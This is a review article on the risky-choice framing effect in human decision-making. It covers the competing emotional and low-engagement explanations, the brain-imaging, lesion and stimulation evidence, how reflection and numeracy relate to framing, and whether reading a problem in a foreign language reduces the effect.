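# Reducing the framing effect: reflection, foreign languages and who resists

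## The framing effect and its competing explanations: emotion or too little thought

The framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently. For example, people prefer ground beef labeled "75% lean" to beef labeled "25% fat", and they accept a medical treatment more readily when told its survival rate rather than its mortality rate (Sher and McKenzie, *Framing Effects and Rationality*). Most research concerns choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. A gain frame describes the outcomes as what people save or keep, and a loss frame describes the same outcomes as what they lose. People tend to choose the sure outcome in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

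Researchers disagree about what causes the framing effect, and what might reduce it depends on the cause. One view is that words such as "lose" and "die" provoke feelings that sway the choice. Another is that people who follow the frame are not thinking very much. A more radical view is that many of them have understood the question in a sensible way that the experimenters did not intend, which would leave less to correct.

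### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. Some participants read the gain frame and others the loss frame.

| Frame | Sure programme | Risky programme | Majority choice |
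|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A: "200 people will be saved" | B: 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% chose A |
| Loss | C: "400 people will die" | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% chose D |

If 200 of the 600 people live, then 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same, since each carries one chance in three that everyone lives and two in three that everyone dies. B saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, the number A saves for certain. Under D, 2/3 × 600 = 400 people die on average, the number who die for certain under C. A person may reasonably prefer either the sure programme or the risky one, but it seems unreasonable for that preference to depend on the wording. Such a preference violates invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same preference.

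Tversky and Kahneman explained the pattern with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life or pound counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the usual formula, in which a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so people prefer the sure programme. The factor 2.25 can be ignored when comparing losses, since it multiplies both sides. The 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 and the two-in-three chance of 600 deaths about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. This calculation takes the probabilities at face value, though the full theory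 also adjusts them. The formula fits the choices but does little to explain why a change of verb should move the reference point. Emotion and lack of thought are rival explanations for this.

There is little doubt that the framing effect exists, but it is usually smaller than in 1981, when the share choosing the sure programme differed by 50 percentage points between the frames. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems in which 63% of participants took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. His overall estimate is about d = 0.60, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the two groups' averages.

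### One frame or both

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment used a between-subjects design, in which each person saw one frame and the effect was the difference between the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both frames, and the effect is the inconsistency between that person's answers.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose 100 people read the disease problem in the gain frame and 70 of them choose the sure programme. Another 100 read it in the loss frame and only 30 choose the sure programme. Everyone then sees the problem in the other frame on the next page. All 200 recognise it and repeat their first answer because they don't want to look foolish. The within-subjects measure shows no framing effect, because nobody has reversed a preference. Yet the two groups' first answers differ by 40 percentage points, which suggests that at least 80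 or so of the 200 would have answered differently had they started with the other page. Outside the laboratory, a patient or an investor often sees only one description, so the first page is the part of the experiment most like ordinary life.

### "At least 200"

The claim that people violate invariance assumes that they read the numbers as the experimenters do. The psychologist David Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls this assumption "proof by arithmetic" and thinks it naive about language. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400 people, and a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will live. Programme A is then better than B, which saves 200 on average. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, then C is worse than D. On this reading, A and C are not equivalent, and someone who would choose A in the gain frame and D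 in the loss frame is choosing the better programme both times.

Mandel tested the idea with a version of the problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After participants had chosen, he asked them what the number in the sure option meant to them. Of these participants, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared among those who read the number as a minimum, but not among those who read it as exact. When he completed the description, so that the sure plan would save 200 people and not save 400, the share of "at least" readings fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

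These results are suggestive, but participants explained their reading only after choosing, and some may have settled on the reading that made their choice look sensible. Adding the word "exactly" to the options is a more direct test. When Mandel did this with about 38 people in each condition, the gap between the frames shrank from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong framing effect, which they reported in *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among 250 of his students, 63% chose to save 200 lives for sure, but only 25% chose to let 400 people die for sure.

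Complete descriptions have a better record of removing the framing effect than the single word does. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, cites eight earlier papers for the claim that the effect typically disappears when both options mention everyone at risk. The newest data go against this claim. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 18 combinations of full and partial descriptions on 906 online participants and 521 students. Partial descriptions accounted for much of the variation in choices, but a considerable framing effect remained. Only 97 people in that experiment had chosen between fully described options, so DeKay repeated it with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw full descriptions, and the effect persisted. Ambiguous numbers can apparently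 enlarge or even create a framing effect, but the effect also seems to occur without them.

Sher and McKenzie question invariance for a different reason: a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent sentences can still tell the listener something. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some reason to believe that it used to be full. In general, if speakers favour wording A over wording B when some background fact holds, hearing A is evidence for that fact, and it is not irrational to act on it. Sher and McKenzie find good evidence that simple labels like "75% lean" carry such information, but are more tentative about choices between gambles. The disease problem is therefore still a fair test of invariance, though not quite as clean as the arithmetic suggests.

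### An emotional pull in the scanner

Benedetto De Martino and three colleagues argued for the emotional explanation in *Frames, Biases, and Rational Decision-Making in the Human Brain* (2006). They placed 20 people in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. On a typical trial, the participant received £50 and chose between a sure amount and a gamble. The sure option read either "keep £20" or "lose £30", both of which left the participant with £20. The gamble, which looked the same in both frames, offered a 40% chance of keeping the whole £50 and otherwise lost it all, so it was also worth £20 on average.

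Participants gambled on 42.9% of trials framed as gains and 61.6% of trials framed as losses. Everyone saw both frames, but there were so many trials that a person could hardly match each "keep" with its "lose" counterpart and stay consistent on purpose.

De Martino and colleagues then compared brain activity during frame-consistent choices (the sure option in the gain frame or the gamble in the loss frame) and contrary choices (the reverse). Both kinds include gain and loss trials, sure options and gambles, so a difference between them should not merely reflect seeing the word "lose" or the excitement of gambling. The amygdala, a brain region that researchers have long associated with fear, was more active during frame-consistent choices. The anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with conflict and effortful control, was more active during contrary ones. This looks like a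 quick emotional response that effort can sometimes overrule.

The differences between participants fit the emotional account less well. Amygdala activity did not predict who resisted the frame, although one might expect it to if a stronger emotional response meant a stronger bias. Resistance instead correlated with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes (r = 0.8). The emotional account could still be right if everyone responds emotionally to the frame and only some people correct for it.

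A correlation of 0.8 from 20 people has a wide margin of error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.92. Orbitofrontal activity might therefore account for anything from 31% to 84% of the variation in resistance to framing. The standard calculation converts r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 1.10 here, with a standard error of 1/√(20 − 3), or 0.24. It then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the results back to correlations.

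Even that interval is valid only if the researchers chose the spot in advance. In a brain-wide search, they calculate a correlation at thousands of points and report a peak among those that pass a threshold. With 20 people and a customary threshold of p < 0.001, a point passes only if its correlation is at least about 0.65. If the true correlation were 0.5 throughout some region, fewer than one point in five would pass, all of them because chance had raised their measured correlation, and the peak would be the point it had raised most. The link between the orbitofrontal cortex and resistance to framing may well be real, but the correlation is probably below 0.8, and researchers would need a new sample to estimate how far below.

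### People without a working amygdala

If the amygdala produces the framing effect, people without one should not show it. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, gave the same kind of task to 34-year-old twin sisters with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare congenital condition that had damaged the whole amygdala on both sides of the brain. Twenty healthy women, the comparison group, gambled 22.6 percentage points more often in the loss frame than in the gain frame. The sisters also gambled more often in the loss frame, by 15 and 18 points. They seemed more willing than most of the healthy women to gamble in either frame, but this difference was not statistically significant.

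Talmi and colleagues found no significant difference between the sisters' framing effects and those of the healthy women, but the healthy women varied too widely for that comparison to reveal much. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 24 points, so someone with no framing effect would have been less than one standard deviation below their average. The stronger evidence is that both sisters showed a framing effect in the usual direction and of a fairly ordinary size. Talmi and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may be active during frame-consistent choices without causing them, or that it may matter in most people but other regions had taken over its role in the sisters, who were born with the disease. Two patients are too few to decide between these interpretations. Other parts of the brain are also involved in emotion, so the result weakens the claim about the amygdala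 more than the claim about feelings.

### Low engagement

In *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion*, Li, Smith and colleagues (2017) tested the two explanations against each other with a much larger sample. They scanned 232 people and analysed data from 143, each of whom had faced 126 choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Participants gambled on 55.0% of loss trials and 36.6% of gain trials, a gap very close to the one De Martino found. The earlier brain findings also replicated. The amygdala was more active when participants chose in line with the frame, and the anterior cingulate was more active when they chose against it.

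But the amygdala was one of many regions more active during frame-consistent choices. Li and colleagues compared the whole pattern of activity with maps from Neurosynth, a database of more than 8,000 published imaging studies that links patterns of brain activity to terms such as "emotion", "resting" and "executive". Activity during frame-consistent choices most resembled the maps of a brain at rest, and activity during contrary choices most resembled the maps of a brain working on a task. The resemblance to emotion maps was weaker. From trial to trial, more rest-like activity predicted a frame-consistent choice, even after controlling for response time, but more emotion-like activity did not. Rest-like activity predicted playing safe on gain trials and gambling on loss trials, so it cannot simply be a sign of caution.

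This evidence has some gaps. Li and colleagues did not measure anyone's feelings directly, and the brain network that is active at rest is also active when people think about one another. Similarity to the maps of a working brain did not predict individual choices. The analysis also excluded 61 people because their choices varied too little, including any who always gambled or always played safe. People who always choose the same way show no framing effect, so the sample was missing some of those who resisted it best.

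Low engagement also cannot be the whole explanation. It may explain why people fail to correct a first impression, but not why that impression favours the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Kühberger reviews, offers a possible explanation that doesn't involve emotion: people reduce the numbers to a gist. In the gain frame, the choice is then between "some people will be saved" and "some or none will be saved", so the sure option sounds better. In the loss frame, it is between "some will die" and "some or none will die", so the gamble sounds better.

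Feeling could explain the direction of the first impression equally well, and there is evidence for this beyond brain scans. Talmi and colleagues cite measurements showing that skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, was higher in the loss frame than in the gain frame. Gosling and Moutier (2017) cancelled the framing effect by lowering the probability of a gain, and in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* they attribute the effect to the pleasant feeling that a likely gain arouses. Feeling may well set the direction of the first impression, while disengagement leaves that impression uncorrected.

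### Brain stimulation

Brain stimulation comes closer to testing a cause than imaging does, because it changes the activity that imaging only records during a choice. Kroker, Wyczesany and colleagues (2022), in *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making*, stimulated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They note that patients with damage there show a larger framing effect than other people. Participants received a weak electric current through the scalp for ten minutes and then played a version of the gambling task. Each participant did this on two days, once with a current meant to excite the region and once with a current meant to inhibit it.

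The framing effect was smaller after the exciting current than after the inhibiting one. Nearly all the change came in the loss frame, where people gambled less often, and Kroker and colleagues conclude that the stimulation had weakened the influence of negative feeling. But because both treatments were active, the inhibiting current may have enlarged the effect instead of the exciting current reducing it. Participants also judged the odds better after the exciting current, accepting more of the gambles they would probably win and fewer of those they would probably lose. Clearer thinking would explain this as well as calmer feelings would.

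Later experiments with similar methods do not seem to have shown which of the two explanations is right. *Excitatory stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces cognitive gambling biases* attributes the improvement to a third explanation, better learning from feedback. In *Self-referencing versus other-referencing in gambling*, the difference in brain activity between the frames was again smaller after the exciting current, but it correlated only weakly with how pleasant people found the outcomes (r = 0.22). Kühberger reviewed the imaging work in 2023 and concluded that it could not show which account of framing is right either.

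### Two possible remedies

If people follow the frame because they give the problem too little thought, making them think more should reduce the effect. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) describes two experiments that tried this. Takemura (1994) asked some participants to justify their choice in the disease problem in writing, and the framing effect vanished among them. Almashat and colleagues (2008) had people list the advantages and disadvantages of medical treatments before choosing, and the effect shrank. People who write out reasons may simply work out what happens to the other 400 people, so these results do not show that thinking calmed an emotion. If too little thought is the cause, the effect should also be weaker in people with high cognitive ability and in those with a high need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys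 and seeks effortful thinking.

If the framing effect works through emotion, emotional distance may reduce it more than extra thought does. One way to create that distance might be to have people read the problem in a language they learned at school, in which a word like "die" should have less emotional force.

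## Cognitive ability and reflection: consistency without immunity

In 1998, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found some evidence that people with higher cognitive ability are less affected by framing. They gave students both versions of the disease problem, and most made the same choice each time. Those students had higher cognitive ability, on average, than the ones whose choice changed with the wording.

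Stanovich and West took this as evidence about which responses are rational, as well as which people are. Someone who picks the sure programme in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame might have read the problem differently from the experimenters. To judge whether that reading is sensible, Stanovich and West used a principle from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky that the better people understand a sound rule of choice, the more willing they should be to accept it. If changing one's choice with the wording were the more sophisticated response, the most able students should have done it most, but they did it least. This suggests that invariance is the right standard for the disease problem.

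This argument has some force because the results could have gone the other way. In another of their problems, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Students who answered below 10% had lower cognitive ability than those who answered above 90%. By Stanovich and West's principle, this should count against the standard answer of 2%. But the arithmetic seems hard to fault, so I think able people sometimes share a mistake, and their choices are fairly weak evidence of what is rational.

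The 1998 result concerns people who saw both frames, so it leaves open whether able people resist a frame when they see only one. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which ability was unrelated to framing effects and to many other classic biases. In *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues (2023) reported that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, showed a slightly larger framing effect, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich's group limits its conclusion to between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one frame. University students differ less in ability than the general population, which makes any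 correlation harder to find, but the link between ability and consistency had shown up among students too.

### One frame, then two

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested both situations with the same kinds of problem. In their first study, 365 Princeton undergraduates answered up to seven framing problems, each in one frame only. Besides the disease problem, these included a choice between cancer treatments, described by survival or by mortality, and a tax proposal described as a benefit or as a surcharge. Half the students had to briefly justify each choice. All completed an 18-statement questionnaire on need for cognition, and LeBoeuf and Shafir divided them at the median into high and low groups.

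Every problem produced a framing effect. In the disease problem, 28% chose the risky programme in the gain frame and 68% in the loss frame. If thinking protects people from framing, the effect should have been smaller among students who were high in need for cognition or who gave reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir report 28 tests for such differences, four per problem, and one was significant. Seven of the 28 did not involve the frame, so 21 bear on the question, and about one in 21 would be significant by chance at the 5% threshold. The significant result was also the opposite of what we would expect if thinking protected people. In the cancer problem, the frame affected students who justified their choices but had no significant effect on those who did not.

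The study could have missed a modest benefit. For the disease problem, LeBoeuf and Shafir had 234 answers, or about 58 for each combination of frame and need for cognition. With groups that small, the difference between the high and low groups' framing effects would have been significant only if it reached about 24 percentage points, for example 52 points against 28. A large benefit is much less likely, since it should have appeared in at least some of the seven problems.

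In the second study, 292 students saw both frames of two problems. About 50 minutes of other tasks separated the two versions of the disease problem, and the programmes had different names in each. The other problem was a vote between two candidates whose policies stayed the same, but a different candidate represented the status quo in each version. This time, need for cognition made a difference.

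| Chose the same option both times | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 79% | 65% |
| Candidates | 68% | 56% |
| Both problems | 52% | 33% |

LeBoeuf and Shafir then looked at the first answers alone. Among students who began with the gain frame of the disease problem, 25% chose the risky programme, compared with 57% of those who began with the loss frame. The effect did not differ significantly between the low group and the high group, even though the high group had been better at staying consistent.

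These results are compatible because a person can be consistent by repeating a framed answer, as everyone did in the invented example of 200 people. Many students seem to have done this. In the disease problem, 28% of students changed their choice between frames, three-quarters of them in the direction that framing predicts. The net framing effect was therefore 14 points (21% minus 7%), compared with 32 points in the first answers. More than half of the effect disappeared once students answered a second time, although nothing had made their first answers less susceptible to framing.

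This explanation requires students to notice that they have seen the problem before. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a study by Levin and colleagues (2002) in which the two frames came a week apart and need for cognition no longer predicted consistency. Students probably also have to care about giving matching answers.

The second study also bears on the argument that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Bogdanov and colleagues point out that people who read the numbers this way, however able they were, would not regard the two versions as equivalent and so would have no reason to match their answers. The higher consistency of reflective students suggests that many of them did see the versions as equivalent. This supports the idea that people accept invariance as a standard when they can see that it applies, roughly as Stanovich and West had argued. It gives no reason to expect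 the same people to meet that standard when they see only one description.

### Studies that found a benefit

Some earlier experiments found that reflective people resist the framing effect when they see only one frame. Smith and Levin (1996) showed each participant one of two problems, in a single frame, and found a framing effect among people low in need for cognition but not among those high in it. LeBoeuf and Shafir reply that the sample was smaller than theirs and that people high in need for cognition still leaned in the usual direction. Their objection is reasonable, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the two effects differ.

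*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* summarises a narrower benefit found by Simon and colleagues (2004). The framing effect was smaller among people with a high need for cognition only if they also rated themselves good at mathematics or thought deeply about the problem. This makes some sense, because someone who enjoys thinking might spend a long time on the ethics of gambling with lives without working out how many people the sure programme leaves to die.

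Sieck and Yates (1997) reduced the framing effect by asking participants to justify their choice, but participants had to consider the problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then, the share choosing the sure option in the disease problem differed by 18 percentage points between the frames. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that the long delay may have distracted people from the original wording, in which case the improvement came partly from forgetting.

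### Numeracy, cognitive reflection and working memory

Need for cognition measures whether people like to think, not whether they are good at it, so later studies tried other measures. One is the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Another measure is numeracy, or skill at understanding and transforming numbers and probabilities.

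In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, David Mandel and a colleague tested several measures at once on 190 students and 316 online workers. Each participant had a $600 investment that had gone bad, and chose between a gamble and keeping or losing an exact amount for sure. The share choosing the sure option was 24 percentage points higher in the gain frame among the students and 17 points higher among the workers. Cognitive reflection, self-rated numeracy, need for cognition and openness to opposing evidence did not predict who made a frame-consistent choice, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.08 in the combined sample.

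Correlations of this kind will be small even if some people are much more susceptible than others, because a single choice is weak evidence of whether the frame caused it. About 60% of the choices in these experiments were frame-consistent, compared with the 50% expected if the frame had no effect. This 60% would occur if the frame decided the choices of 20% of the participants and the other 80% split evenly between frame-consistent and contrary choices. A test that identified the susceptible 20% perfectly would still correlate only about 0.41 with frame-consistent choice, since half of the other participants would make such choices regardless of the frame. Relative to that maximum, a correlation of 0.08 is equivalent to about 0.2. Thinking style could matter a little, but it does not seem to explain most of the difference between people.

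Numeracy is more consistently linked to smaller framing effects for simple labels than for gambles. When Peters and colleagues (2006) described a student's exam as 74% correct or 26% incorrect, the wording influenced less numerate people more. A numerate reader can convert one percentage into the other with a single subtraction. Peters and Levin (2008) then gave 108 students five problems modelled on the disease problem. Numeracy did not significantly change the framing effect overall. When they left out two problems that had produced no framing effect, the less numerate students showed a somewhat larger effect, but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.07). Highly numerate students did rate the sure option more similarly across frames when they judged it by itself. Converting the number apparently helps people evaluate one option, but they must still decide how much risk to accept.

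One study suggested that greater mental capacity strengthens the framing effect. In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) measured working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) in 85 students by having them check sums while memorising letters. The students then rated the two disease programmes on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure one) to 7 (definitely the risky one). For students one standard deviation above the average in working memory, a statistical model predicted ratings of 3.06 in the gain frame and 4.8 in the loss frame. For students one standard deviation below, the pattern reversed, with predicted ratings of 4.81 in the gain frame and 3.67 in the loss frame. Corbin and colleagues suggested that people with more working memory encode the story in more detail, including its frame.

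The finding did not replicate when Corbin and McElroy joined Bogdanov and colleagues in a preregistered study, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. Among 425 North Americans, the disease problem produced a clear framing effect, with average ratings of 3.14 in the gain frame and 4.51 in the loss frame, but the size of the effect did not depend on working memory. The data were three to four times as likely if working memory and the framing effect were unrelated as if they had a link of the expected size. Combining six framing problems with three memory tests raised this ratio to 21. The team estimated that the original experiment had only a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one reported, and thought the original result was most likely a false positive.

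These findings are compatible with the brain-imaging evidence that people follow the frame when they are less engaged. Li and colleagues compared one choice with the next, whereas these studies compare one person with another. Someone with an excellent memory who enjoys hard problems may still give little thought to a particular question. The practical question is therefore whether people can do something when they choose to make the frame matter less.

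### What a person can do

Slowing down is the simplest option, but most of the evidence for it comes from studies of hurrying. Bogdanov and colleagues cite Takemura (1994) and Guo and colleagues (2017), who found that time pressure enlarged the framing effect. They also cite Igou and Bless (2007), whose results went in the opposite direction, and Whitney and colleagues (2008), who found that a memory task did not enlarge the effect. Avoiding haste is probably sensible, but that doesn't mean someone who has already read the problem at a normal pace will gain much from another few minutes.

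Asking people to justify their choices has reduced the framing effect in some experiments, such as Takemura's in 1994, but not reliably. In Takemura's 1993 experiment, 54% of those asked for reasons chose the risky option in the gain frame and 81% in the loss frame. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect, because a majority preferred the gamble in both frames. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly disagree, because the wording still shifted the choice by 27 percentage points. Their own study, with seven problems, found no general benefit from justification. Its instructions asked students which option they preferred and then why, so some may have chosen first and found reasons afterwards.

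Listing advantages and disadvantages, as Almashat and colleagues had people do, may work better than asking for a justification because it comes before the choice. It also requires people to say something against the option that first appeals to them, which a justification does not. These reasons are plausible, but one successful experiment with medical treatments is weak evidence that listing works generally, especially since justification also looked promising in its early tests.

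Restating the problem in the opposite frame addresses the wording most directly, but its effect depends heavily on timing. If people restate the problem after a first choice, they may discover an inconsistency without learning which answer to change. Many will keep their first answer, as LeBoeuf and Shafir's reflective students did, so the original frame still determines the decision. If they restate it before choosing, both descriptions can influence them. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that earlier researchers had some success with scenarios that combined information from the two frames, although they doubt that people can usually merge the two into a single neutral view. They compare this to viewing an ambiguous drawing of a cube, which can be seen in either of two ways but not both at once.

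Even an explicit warning does not guarantee consistency. At the end of the working-memory experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues showed participants two of the problems again in the opposite frame and told them that the aim was to see whether the wording mattered to them. Their ratings still shifted with the frame. Some may have taken the instruction as an invitation to answer differently, so this was not a strict test of whether they could stay consistent. But it suggests that a person who restates a problem in the other frame may still feel drawn to the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, and will need some other basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

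## Reading the problem in a foreign language

Reflection seems to do little for someone who sees only one description, but a foreign language might help by changing how the reader reacts to it. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) first tested this in *The Foreign-Language Effect*. They saw reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller framing effect in a foreign language.

A foreign language takes more mental effort to use, which could make people rely more on intuition and so make the framing effect larger. But people also react less emotionally to a language they learned later in life. Reprimands and swear words, for example, produce a weaker skin response in a foreign language even when the listener fully understands them. Reading a foreign language is also less automatic, which might make people more deliberate. If either the weaker emotion or the added deliberation matters more than the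 extra effort, the framing effect should be smaller.

### The original experiments

The participants in each experiment shared a native language and had learned the same foreign language, mainly in a classroom. Keysar and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one language and one frame. Afterwards, they asked participants to translate the foreign text and excluded anyone who had not understood the important parts.

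| Experiment | Native language | Foreign language | Average self-rating in the foreign language | People answering in native / foreign language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | English | Japanese | 4.2 out of 7 | 61 / 60 |
| 1b | Korean | English | 4.4 out of 10 | 66 / 78 |
| 1c | English | French | 3.8 out of 10 | 50 / 53 |

Experiment 1a used a disease problem with 600,000 lives at stake and two medicines to choose from. Experiments 1b and 1c kept the numbers but replaced the lives with jobs. In 1a, 77% of those reading English chose the sure medicine in the gain frame and 47% chose it in the loss frame. Among those reading Japanese, the gap was only about 3 points. Experiments 1b and 1c also showed a clear framing effect in the native language and none in the foreign one.

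The Japanese result is imprecise because each combination of language and frame had only about 30 people. For the English gap of 30 points, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/30 + 0.47 × 0.53/30), or about 12 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 7 to 53 points. For the Japanese gap, the standard error is about 13 points and the interval runs from about −22 to 28, which includes both zero and the 22-point gap typical of problems like this. Experiment 1a also doesn't establish that the framing effect was smaller in Japanese than in English, because the difference between the two gaps is 27 points, with an interval from about −7 to 61.

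The case is much stronger when the experiments are combined. Across all 368 people in 1a to 1c, the framing effect depended significantly on language (p < 0.001). Experiment 1d added 56 people who read the standard versions in a foreign language, bringing the number of foreign-language readers to 247. A rough calculation from the reported correlations puts their combined framing effect close to zero, give or take about 12 points. A small effect could remain, but probably not one of the usual size.

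People who struggle with a text may choose at random, and random choices show no framing effect. In Experiment 1d, Keysar and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the jobs problem in Spanish to 84 native English speakers, 28 in each of three conditions. In the two standard versions, 75% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 71% in the loss frame. In the third version, the sure option saved only 1,000 jobs, while the gamble had a two-in-three chance of saving all the jobs. Only 14% chose the sure option in this version, so most participants had read the problem.

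The 14% also allows a rough estimate of how much guessing there could have been. If guessers split evenly between the options and everyone else took the much better gamble, about 28% of participants were guessing. That would reduce a 30-point framing effect to about 22 points, still far more than the 4 points observed. However, the third version described only gains, so it doesn't show how well people understood the word for "lost", though the translations give some reassurance about that.

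Two further experiments tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than an equal gain. Korean students accepted 67% of a series of favourable bets in English and 57% in Korean. The difference appeared only when the stakes were large. In the second experiment, students in Chicago received $15 in cash and could risk it one dollar at a time on a coin toss. A win left them with $2.50, so each bet was worth $1.25 on average. They took 71% of the bets in Spanish and 54% in English.

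Accepting more of these bets raises a person's expected winnings, but a person who had become reckless would also accept more of them. A later experiment at the University of Wrocław separated these possibilities by offering 281 people, mostly students, a choice between 15 Polish złoty and a lottery of about equal average value. It described the chance of winning in words such as "uncertain" and paid participants real money. They took about half the gambles whether they read them in Polish or in English. This suggests that a foreign language doesn't make people reckless, but it doesn't show any general change in their attitude to risk either.

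### Replications and failures

Costa, Foucart and colleagues published the best-known replication, *"Piensa" twice*, in 2013. They gave the disease problem to speakers of Spanish and Arabic, and a version about a company facing a loss of 600,000 euros to another group of Spanish speakers. Each gap below is the difference between frames in the share of people who chose the sure option.

| Problem | Languages (native / foreign) | People | Gap in native language | Gap in foreign language |
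|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Spanish / English | 247 | 34 points | 17 points |
| Disease | Arabic / Hebrew | 129 | 33 points | 10 points |
| Company finances | Spanish / English | 280 | 15 points | 6 points |

The framing effect was smaller in the foreign language in all three groups, but when Costa and colleagues combined the groups, the effect in the foreign languages was still statistically significant (p = 0.04). The evidence for a reduction is also rather weak. In the combined counts, the effect was about 26 percentage points in the native languages and 11 in the foreign ones, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 29 points.

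Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the students in Spain were assigned a language by classroom, with around 50 people in each. Classrooms differ in subject and atmosphere, so 50 students from one room provide less information than 50 assigned separately. The team also published a two-page correction, *Corrigendum to "Piensa" twice* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2015), which is worth checking before relying on the exact percentages.

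Two larger online experiments produced a strong framing effect, but neither showed that it was smaller in a foreign language. The first had 475 speakers of English and Spanish, including native speakers of each language and people who had grown up with both. The second, which the researchers preregistered, had 503 native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Both used a version of the disease problem adapted from Keysar's. A combined analysis did not show a smaller effect in the foreign language either.

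Poor data probably don't explain this failure, because language did affect how participants in the second experiment answered the footbridge dilemma. In that dilemma, pushing a man to his death would stop a trolley from killing five others. About 41% would push him when reading in English and 50% when reading in Spanish. The participants were older than Keysar's students and probably used their second language more in daily life. This might explain the different result, although the researchers suggested it only after seeing the data.

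Meta-analyses are more favourable, but they mostly measure effects other than framing. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, concluded that a foreign language reduces risk aversion and makes people more willing to accept harm for a better overall outcome. People can become less risk-averse without the framing effect shrinking. If they gamble 10 percentage points more often in both frames, the gap between the frames is unchanged.

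A larger meta-analysis, published the following year, covered 91 experiments with 13,886 participants. It found that unbiased or utilitarian choices were more common in a foreign language, with an odds ratio of 1.34 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.6). If half of people would make such a choice in their native language, about 57% would do so in the foreign one. But results varied so much that the true odds ratio in a new experiment might be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.11, which would change the same 50% to anywhere from 22% to 86%.

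Only about a fifth of those experiments involved decisions under risk, and the rest used moral dilemmas. Only about nine used the disease problem. Results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of problem, but with so few risk experiments, a difference would have been hard to detect. For problems like the disease problem, the meta-analysis counted only choices in the loss frame, so a change could reflect either a smaller framing effect or a change in people's willingness to gamble regardless of the frame.

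The effect of a foreign language on moral judgment now looks weaker than it first did. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014), the share willing to push the man rose from 20% in the native language to 33% in the foreign one. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reported a larger increase, from 13% of those reading Italian to 40% of those reading English or German. But the two preregistered studies in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) had inconsistent results. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found only a very small effect, and only for dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim.

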